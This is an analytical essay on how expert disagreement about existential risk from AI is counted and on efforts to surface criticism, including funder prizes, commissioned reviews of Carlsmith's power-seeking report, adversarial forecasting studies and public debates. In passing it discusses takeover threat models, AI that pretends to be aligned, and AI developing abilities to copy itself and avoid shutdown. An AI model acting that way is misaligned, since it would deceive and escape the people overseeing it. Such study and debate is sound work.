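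None of these surveys of AI authors covers the results of 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question, but still compared their answers with those the human researchers had given in 2023. LEAP may help, because its organisers have started repeating old questions, beginning with one from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

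Public opinion is an even less stable baseline. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Whether the public or experts seem more concerned also depends on the question. In Britain, 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. But in LEAP, members of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%.

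### The argument for undercounting

The claim that dissent is systematically undercounted on AI safety's side of the debate has three premises:

1. Many qualified people doubt the case for catastrophe.
2. Their view is rarer in what people publish, cite and teach than among those people.
3. The quality of the arguments does not explain the difference.

#### Do many qualified people disagree?

The first premise is the easiest to support. Besides the 42% who gave less than a 5% chance, 55% of the AI authors Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median participant rated only one, taking actions to gain power, below an even chance, so doubt about the step that Thorstad attacks is fairly common.

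Interviews show a similar pattern. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the top AI companies. Academics probably have fewer reasons to believe in such growth, and also see less of the newest models.

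Most of these doubters still consider the subject legitimate. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought others overstated those risks. In 2023, 70% of AI authors surveyed wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. A survey that counted only people who, like LeCun, put the chance of catastrophe near zero would find far fewer dissenters.

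#### Is their view rarer in print?

The evidence for the second premise varies by venue. Introductory safety courses assign few works by sceptics, but nobody has compared citation totals for matched works. Criticism is easier to find in the media. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called talk of doomsday a distraction. A newspaper reader could easily think this is the majority view.

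Some dissent within AI safety never reaches print. McLean interviewed 17 safety experts, of whom seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. McLean observed that many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. If people write down standard views more readily than doubts, the field's publications make it look more united than it is. The interviews could not show how large this effect is, because everyone McLean approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available.

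#### Does merit explain the difference?

Good editors and teachers leave out bad arguments, so a ratio below 1 may be a sign of good judgement. In the invented example above, sceptics made up 40% of the group and 20% of the texts. Suppose half the sceptics relied on a claim that later events had refuted. Removing them leaves 20 sceptics and 60 believers of every 100 people in the group, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But an honest researcher would also have to remove believers with bad reasons. If that removed a third of all believers, sceptics would make up 20 of the remaining 60 people, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

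Some sceptics clearly relied on claims that are now out of date. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was "too far away to be worth worrying about". The Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each, provide a clearer test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of experts gave AI no more than about a 30% chance of solving one by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved in November 2026. Authors now have good reason to stop citing papers that say AI cannot do such things, except as history. This affects arguments against the first premise of the basic case for danger far more than arguments about goals or power.

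Another possibility is that sceptics have never encountered the arguments. Field asked participants about four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% believed that someone could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

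Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so each explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation.

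Unfamiliarity with AI risk terms could also be a result of dismissing the risk rather than a cause. An astronomer who decided at eighteen that astrology was false probably cannot define its technical terms, and learning them would be unlikely to change the astronomer's mind. Likewise, a researcher who dismissed AI risk after one article would score badly on Field's test because of that dismissal, whether or not it was right. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, though most did not know the term for the argument. Field also had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed, although only 87 people reached the final part.

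Grace and colleagues found a modest difference in a much larger sample. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. This could be because thinking about the danger makes people more worried or because worried people think about it more. An appendix table shows a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That is hard to reconcile with another table, which gives the same group a median of 5%.

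Forecasting records do not settle which side reasons better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, forecasters were mostly right about five tests of AI's research skills, and three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, though the superforecasters had thought extinction much less likely. A person can predict test scores well and still be wrong about what a highly capable system would do.

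The best reason to accept the third premise is the motivation gap. If it has kept the strongest sceptical case from being written, a teacher who compares the available texts fairly may still be comparing one side's best work with the other side's early attempts. But nobody can judge a case that hasn't been written, and people could defend any weak position indefinitely in the same way. The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Sceptics, especially those who doubted AI's abilities, are probably scarce partly because their arguments were weaker, but no study shows how much of the shortage this explains.

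### Were worried researchers undercounted too?

People who fear AI have the opposite complaint, that universities ignored them for years. Surveys are better evidence for this than memories of mockery. In 2016 the median AI author gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, the same as in 2023, and 49% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Yet Krueger remembers the subject as very fringe in academia around that time. Evidently, many researchers who would admit to some risk on an anonymous form didn't discuss it or write about it.

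That does not prove that reviewers rejected papers about the danger. A researcher who had never considered extinction before opening the survey might answer 5% and then forget about it, and few people start a research programme because of an estimate like that. But by the standard that sceptics apply to safety courses today, worry was undercounted at machine learning conferences at the time.

### Does the press exaggerate alarm?

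O'Donovan and colleagues say the media and policymakers give existential risk more prominence than researchers' worries justify. Their colleague Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes years of headlines full of warnings from "doomers". Neither piece includes a count of headlines. Researchers could produce one through a content analysis, in which two people separately classify a sample of news stories using written rules, to see whether they agree. No published content analysis seems to compare coverage of AI catastrophe with a survey of expert opinion, so complaints of too much or too little coverage rest on impressions.

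Even with a perfect count, whether a view is undercounted depends on the baseline. If 15% of news stories about AI's dangers were mainly about extinction, that share would be five times the 3% of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, but only about 0.4 times the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The press would be overcounting alarm by the first baseline and undercounting it by the second.

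Reporters also choose whom to quote. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects recent estimates from current and former employees of AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, Geoffrey Irving put the risk at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do nothing and companies do not slow down. These people are knowledgeable, but they are not a random sample of their colleagues. A story that gave equal space to one of them and to LeCun would leave out the typical researcher, whose answer lies between the two, and could overcount both firm sceptics and people who are strongly alarmed.

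A useful content analysis would therefore record each quoted person's view as well as the story's subject, and code headlines separately, since many people read only those. It would also need to cover several years, because a sample from September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic staff alarmed Congress, would differ greatly from one taken when most AI news was about new products.

### An answer for each venue

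The judgements below use AI authors in 2023 as the baseline where possible and count people who gave less than a 5% chance as sceptics. "High" confidence means better data would probably not reverse the answer, and "low" means it easily could.

| Venue | Whose view might be missing | Undercounted? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory AI safety courses | Sceptics | Yes | High |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Sceptics | Probably | Moderate |
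| Scholarly writing about catastrophe | Sceptics | Probably | Low |
| Machine learning conferences, 2010s | Worried researchers | Yes | Moderate |
| Machine learning conferences, 2026 | Either side | No clear sign | Low |
| AI ethics courses | Worried researchers | Probably | Moderate |
| Popular books | Sceptics who accept that AI will be very capable | Yes | Moderate |
| Popular books | Critics of AI companies | No | Moderate |
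| Citations | Either side | Unknown | – |
| News coverage | Either side | Unknown | – |

Only the safety courses allow a rough estimate of the size of any undercount. Three of the 30 required items (10%) on BlueDot's pages from early 2026 included some dissent. Dividing that by the 42% baseline gives a ratio of about 0.24. Many of the 30 items may take no position on catastrophe, and if only half take one, the ratio doubles to 0.48. BlueDot has since added a section on objections, which could raise the ratio further. If safety researchers were the baseline instead, the course might not undercount sceptics at all.

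Nobody has measured the share of LessWrong posts that argue catastrophe is unlikely, so confidence in that row is based mainly on who joins the forum and whose votes count most. The forum may represent its members' views fairly but still be a poor guide to what AI researchers elsewhere think.

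## Prizes, commissioned reviews and structured debates meant to restore balance

Several funders and researchers have tried to bring out missing criticism, either by paying for it or by having opponents work through their disagreements. These efforts usually produced new criticism, but most organisers did not measure whether it led anyone to change an estimate, a grant or a research plan.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

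The largest offer came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI. Beckstead and colleagues thought it quite possible that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow", and hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the answer. They also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily explain what is wrong with the case for danger but can't be bothered, since a prize that large ought to give anyone enough motivation.

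| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes a catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

On the first claim, the thresholds slightly favoured sceptics. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 15% chance means odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. To win $500,000, a sceptic had to cut those odds by a factor of 2.3, whereas a worried author had to raise them by a factor of 3.1. For the top prize, the factors were about 6 and 17.

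Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. So they planned a second jury of superforecasters, chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment, that could recommend prizes for entrants the fund had passed over. They also offered $200,000 for the best critique of each estimate, even if it changed nobody's mind.

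Other parts of the design favoured people who already thought as the fund did. The staff did not plan to read every entry and would rely partly on trusted researchers to point out the good ones. They liked arguments laid out as premises and conclusions, with explicit probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues, who object to asking for such probabilities at all, would have been at a disadvantage.

The test never finished because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that payment seemed very unlikely and advised entrants to save their work for a smaller contest at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

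*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) described the contest as the "spiritual successor" to the FTX prize. The contest drew 135 entries, six of which won a total of $225,000.

| Winner | Prize | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Pope | $50,000 | Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
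| Wheaton | $37,500 | By default, the chance that an AI system only pretends to be aligned is under 1% |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past cases give a starting estimate for the chance of an AI takeover |
| Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from causing extinction |
| Bates | $25,000 | Estimates of AI risk should allow for uncertainty about each step |

The organisers gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that they considered the best recent challenge to their views on AI. They had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, so it was not an outside critic.

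The contest succeeded in producing sceptical writing, but there is much less sign that it changed Open Philanthropy's views. When a reader asked what the organisation had learned, Jason Schukraft replied in the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The winners were more sceptical than the judges because the judges had been looking for the best challenges. Schukraft named no entry that had changed anyone's estimate. Open Philanthropy has continued to give large sums to work on transformative AI, so the essays evidently did not persuade its staff to leave the field.

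The judges also said that they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they liked some for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected. But they did not identify these arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell which points had impressed the judges, and expected most of the effort to be wasted. He had already published a rebuttal of the essay on markets, and regretted not entering it.

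That essay argues that people who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expect powerful AI. Rates were not high, so either investors were wrong or powerful AI was far off. Several readers thought investors had obviously not considered the possibility. Matthew Barnett pointed out that exciting news about AI might make people more eager to invest, which would push rates down instead. Another reader defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake have good reason to be right. The list of winners does not mention this useful exchange.

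The prize money was also small compared with the work. It averaged about $1,700 per entry across all 135, which might pay for a week or two of a professional's time. A sceptic who needed two years to write the missing book would have needed a reason other than the money.

### Whether sponsors reward mild dissent

A 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism covered much more than AI. The organisers planned to give away $100,000 (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022, *Announcing a contest*) but paid $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. The top prizes went to two posts on how the charity evaluator GiveWell calculates cost-effectiveness, a review of a well-known forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, and an essay on the ethics of creating new people. Alex Bates, who wrote the GiveWell posts, won $25,000 in this contest and the same amount from Open Philanthropy a year later.

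In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz examined what the contest announcement said the judges would and would not reward. The judges gave the essay $1,000, although many of them disagreed with it. They noted that they all had a conflict of interest in judging it. Another member of the effective altruism forum later reviewed the 31 winners and counted only four that criticised the movement itself, by giving members a reason to think less of it or leave. Most of the others proposed improvements to particular models, organisations or ideas.

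One losing entry illustrates the objection. It argued that the movement had a conflict of interest over its large donor Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. A judge thought the subject was important but was unsure about even recommending the essay. FTX collapsed about a month after the results came out. The judges could not have known that would happen, and the essay was about conflicts of interest, not fraud. Still, an outside jury with no connection to the donor might have ranked it higher.

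Open Philanthropy's contest is evidence against the simplest form of the objection. A funder that believed AI might cause a catastrophe gave $37,500 to an author who put the probability of one of the main routes to catastrophe below 1%. The judges rewarded strong disagreement about the size of the danger, but none of the six winning entries appears, from its title, to argue that the funder should not exist or that its whole way of reasoning about the future is worthless. Neither contest shows how a well-argued entry of this kind would do.

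The judges of the 2022 contest also rewarded academic criticism. Thorstad won $1,000 for a paper arguing that pessimism about existential risk makes it harder rather than easier to justify spending heavily to reduce it. The organisers gave another $1,000 for the top comment, which answered the paper. Paying for the reply as well costs little and puts both arguments on one page. Open Philanthropy could have done the same for the rebuttals Mowshowitz and others had written.

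The clearest change to result from any of these prizes concerned deworming, not AI. Three authors argued that GiveWell had overestimated how long the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms last. GiveWell agreed that a correction would lower its estimate, and said that making the correction earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The criticism concerned one number in a published spreadsheet, and the people who used that number could check it. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way, so criticism of such an estimate is less likely to have so visible an effect.

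A judge who read 170 of the entries reports in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most entrants made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011, and that many academics attacked a version of the movement that was years out of date. The judge also thought that fundamental criticism works slowly, which would be another reason why visible effects are rare. In this account, the criticism makes a reader notice a problem slightly more often, and after about three years the reader has changed a great deal and forgotten the essay responsible. That may well be true, but a sponsor that had ignored every entry could give the same explanation for the lack of visible effects.

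### Commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy tried a different method with Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, asking people with a range of views to review a draft. In December 2021 Carlsmith, who worked there, published most of the reviews with his replies. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) now lists twelve, including two he added later. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it published in that form. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters.

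The reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. The table shows their probabilities for two of the premises, along with each reviewer's overall probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Alignment is difficult | Failures end in human disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 95% | – | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
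| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Joe Carlsmith (author) | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| 21 superforecasters (median) | 58% | 5% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
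| Anonymous computer scientist | – | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Soares's estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Half the twelve reviewers gave 2% or less, so Open Philanthropy clearly did not choose only people who agreed with it. Because everyone answered the same questions, readers can also see where the disagreement lies. The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would correct failures before losing control. Thorstad and Wallace both call themselves sceptics but share almost no reasons for their scepticism.

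The shared format may have distorted the answers. Soares and Kokotajlo objected that multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give numbers that are too low, because people underestimate how much one failure raises the chance of the next. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises, for example, multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly. Lifland thought the report's focus on how people might avoid catastrophe, instead of on what would have to go right, also pushed estimates down.

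Reviewers' opinions also changed. Aschenbrenner gave only a 25% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Three years later, he argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. Progress in AI during those years is more likely to have changed his view than anything in the other reviews.

Carlsmith's own estimate rose from 5% to over 10% by May 2022, after most of the reviews were public. He notes the change in a one-line update to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) without giving a reason. After the superforecasters' reviews he became somewhat less confident in his reasoning, though their written arguments had not moved him much. He had expected thoughtful people to disagree with him, and he doubted how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to questions about 2070.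 The effect was modest, but this is one of the few cases in which someone has said publicly how much commissioned criticism of their work changed their mind.

It is unclear whether the reviews influenced later writing. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers citing the report also mention the reviews. Carlsmith added links to them on the report's arXiv page only in August 2024, more than two and a half years after publishing them, so many early readers probably never knew they existed. Beckstead did know of the reviews, and wrote that they had helped to varying degrees but would not have won one of the Future Fund's large prizes. The Alignment Journal plans to print a reviewer's abstract with each paper, so readers would not need a separate link to learn of the review.

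### Forecasters who tried to resolve their disagreement

In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. One participant later said that their group had barely argued, and that outsiders overestimated how much work went into the forecasts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study on AI risk as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would change their minds.

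The second study was smaller and more intensive. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The worried participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. All 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls.

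| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 |
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median chance of AI that outdoes people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Median date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

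The worried group's median fell by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard in the project. The 22 people ended almost as far apart as they began, after spending roughly 1,200 hours in total if the median hours are typical.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case is not a good explanation for the result. A reader did notice, however, that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Sceptics usually put less effort into this debate, but here they worked about two and a half times as many hours as their opponents and were more likely to meet deadlines. Recruiting sceptics and giving them a structured task can evidently close the motivation gap, but closing it did not change the result.

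The groups spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates most. The best would be settled by 2030, and one of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration of this kind. Years of progress without one would reassure the worried group. But by the researchers' measure, learning the answer to one of the top questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair's estimates, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

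Even a good crux may not bring people together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and would move to 30% if testers found the dangerous abilities, or 15% if they did not. A sceptic at 0.1% would move to 1% or 0.02%. If testers found the abilities, the gap between the two would grow from about 25 percentage points to 29, but the worried forecaster's estimate would fall from 250 times the sceptic's to 30 times. If they did not, the gap would narrow to about 15 points, but the ratio would rise to 750. Whether the two have come closer therefore depends on whether researchers measure the gap or the ratio.

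Much of the disagreement was about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. Over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30% for a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. To decide whether to change their minds, worried participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, and sceptics about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power, so research that settled one side's doubts would often not persuade the other.

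Readers disagreed about the sceptics' distrust of theory. One suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but argued that if a long theoretical argument fails to convince clever people with excellent forecasting records, that is still a strong sign that the argument is not good enough. This reader thought that was particularly true when the argument's supporters would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Both points have some force, since the superforecasters had less reason to want a particular answer, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

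Most of the study's questions will be settled in 2030. No repeat with the same 22 people seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though AI improved a great deal in that time and many people's estimates must have changed. The nearest thing is the Forecasting Research Institute's check on short-term forecasts from the earlier tournament, which favoured neither side. Asking the 22 for new forecasts now would be inexpensive and would show whether events had changed their estimates more than eight weeks of argument did.

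Small changes in belief also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields. When asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had evolved a bit. Those scholars could often run a new experiment together, but the forecasters could not test their predictions for 2100 that way.

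### Public debates

On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and Mitchell. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a swing of three percentage points against the motion, and the organisers declared the sceptics the winners.

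Under the rules, the side that gains support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. A three-point swing from 67% would leave about 64% who thought AI was an existential threat. The organisers' news page, Munk Debates (2023), says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinion, but that doesn't follow from the swing. If 10% had moved to the sceptics and 7% the other way, the swing would be the same, but 17% would have changed their minds. A yes-or-no vote also misses anyone who became much more or less worried without changing their vote.

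The survey at Soares's talk at Harvard, which measured probabilities, found a larger effect. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also breaks the answers down by experience. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

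Soares was the only advocate at that event, and he also co-wrote the study. His interviewer put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, but nobody on stage was trying to win the case against him. The sceptics in the Munk debate were, and the audience there hardly moved overall. The two events differed in audience, question and year, so comparing them can't show that the opponent made the difference. Organisers could test this inexpensively by randomly assigning people to hear a speaker alone or the same speaker against a capable sceptic.

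### Joint texts and criticism from inside

The "AI 2027" and *AI as Normal Technology* teams tried to write down what they agreed on. By then, Kokotajlo had debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lifland had debated Kapoor. The AI Futures Project had then published a rebuttal of six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor said a middle ground was hard to find because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

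In November 2025 the two teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It opens with their disagreement over how much AI will change the world in the next decade. An AI-generated abstract of Kapoor et al. (2025) lists several points that both teams accept. They expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, but to have an economic effect comparable to the internet's. They agree that alignment is unsolved, so AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also agree that companies should be required to be open about their work and accept outside audits, and that governments should prevent unmonitored attempts to have AI improve itself.

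This is a surprisingly long list for people who disagree about whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea. Legislators can act on the shared proposals without deciding who is right. The list is less useful to students trying to understand the dispute, because authors looking for common ground have reason to leave out their sharpest objections. The article reached at least BlueDot's students, but neither team has published evidence that the exercise changed its own forecasts or its readers' opinions.

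Grace's counterarguments are another attempt to supply the missing case, this time from inside the field. Grace thought AI risk was a reasonable concern and did not claim that the gaps in the argument for danger were impossible to fill. For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if it mattered. In one such world, AI systems trade shares, make films and run election campaigns, but none tries to take over the universe to do its job better, because none pursues a single goal with perfect consistency.

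The best-known part of the essay compares human values with faces. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single component of human values, such as boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace replied that a face without a nose also looks terrible, yet image generators almost never leave it out. AI that learns from enough examples might therefore learn values just as well. Soares answered that a system asked for the most face-like image possible would produce something that does not look human. Defenders of the analogy said that image generators produce typical faces and do not search for extreme ones. Others replied that an AI pursuing a goal, unlike an image generator, would search for extremes.

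That exchange identified a real technical disagreement, which most prize entries did not do. But the discussion was among people who already knew the subject, and Soares apologised for giving the essay only a tweet's worth of attention. One reader thought the unlikely conditions in Grace's safe worlds strengthened the case for danger, and put the risk at 80%. Nobody measured whether other readers' estimates changed.

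### The risk of false balance

Efforts to restore balance can create false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. Broadcasters did this when they paired a climate scientist with someone who denied that the planet was warming. If the best arguments for AI danger are much stronger than the replies, a debate with two speakers on each side misleads the audience, and a prize gives weak essays undeserved credibility.

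Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI safety, raised a similar worry about Open Philanthropy's prize winners. He thought several of them had hopeless methods or were very weak evidence, and feared that people would defer to a prestigious funder and add them to reading lists. Another reader replied that the community would be at fault if it deferred too readily, and that the judges had clearly said they did not endorse everything. Stein-Perlman answered that people would still take a prize as a sign that something is worth reading. That seems right, because far more people see the list of winners than read the caveats beneath it.

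The objection is weaker against the other designs. Carlsmith's reviewers were not chosen to represent each side equally, and their estimates appear next to their reasons, so a reader who finds Thorstad's number absurd can identify the premise responsible for it. The 22 forecasters also reported their disagreement without presenting the midpoint as a sensible compromise.

People who object to false balance also have to know which side is stronger, which is much of what this dispute is about. Climate scientists had reached broad agreement from decades of measurements. AI researchers have not, and surveys of AI authors show substantial numbers on both sides of almost any threshold. Avoiding false balance is a good reason to exclude the claim that AI will never do advanced mathematics, which events have refuted, but not Thorstad's claim that useful power need not lead to the pursuit of power,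 which is unsettled. Organisers can reduce the risk of false balance by publishing the judges' main objections to each winner and commissioning replies.

### How good the evidence is

The ranking below concerns how well each effort measured its effects. A high place does not mean that the effort changed many minds.

| Rank | Effort | What the organisers measured | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
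| 1 | Forecasting Research Institute's two studies | Both sides' forecasts over eight weeks and four months | Little or no convergence |
| 2 | Harvard event | Audience estimates before and after | Newcomers became more worried |
| 3 | Munk Debate | Audience vote before and after | Three-point swing to the sceptics |
| 4 | Reviews of Carlsmith's report | Reviewers' estimates, without a before-and-after comparison | Author slightly less sure of his reasoning |
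| 5 | Open Philanthropy's contest | No published measurement | An organiser said the judges' views had moved little |
| 6 | Effective altruism criticism contest | No published measurement | GiveWell accepted a correction on deworming |
| – | Joint article; Grace's counterarguments | No outcome data on beliefs or funding | Unknown |
| – | Future Fund prize | Ended before judging | None |

Even the top entry had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of eight weeks of argument from the effect of the news during those weeks. GPT-4 had come out only a month before the eight weeks began, and 22 participants are too few to detect a small effect. The finding that the two groups remained far apart is more reliable, because the gap was very large and the earlier tournament gave the same result.

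A funder could measure the effect of its next contest much better at little extra cost. Before opening the entries, it could ask its grantmaking staff for their probability estimates and planned spending, then later give a random half of them the winning essays and the best replies to read. If it asked all of them again after a month and after a year, it would learn whether the essays had changed anyone's estimates and whether spending had changed accordingly.
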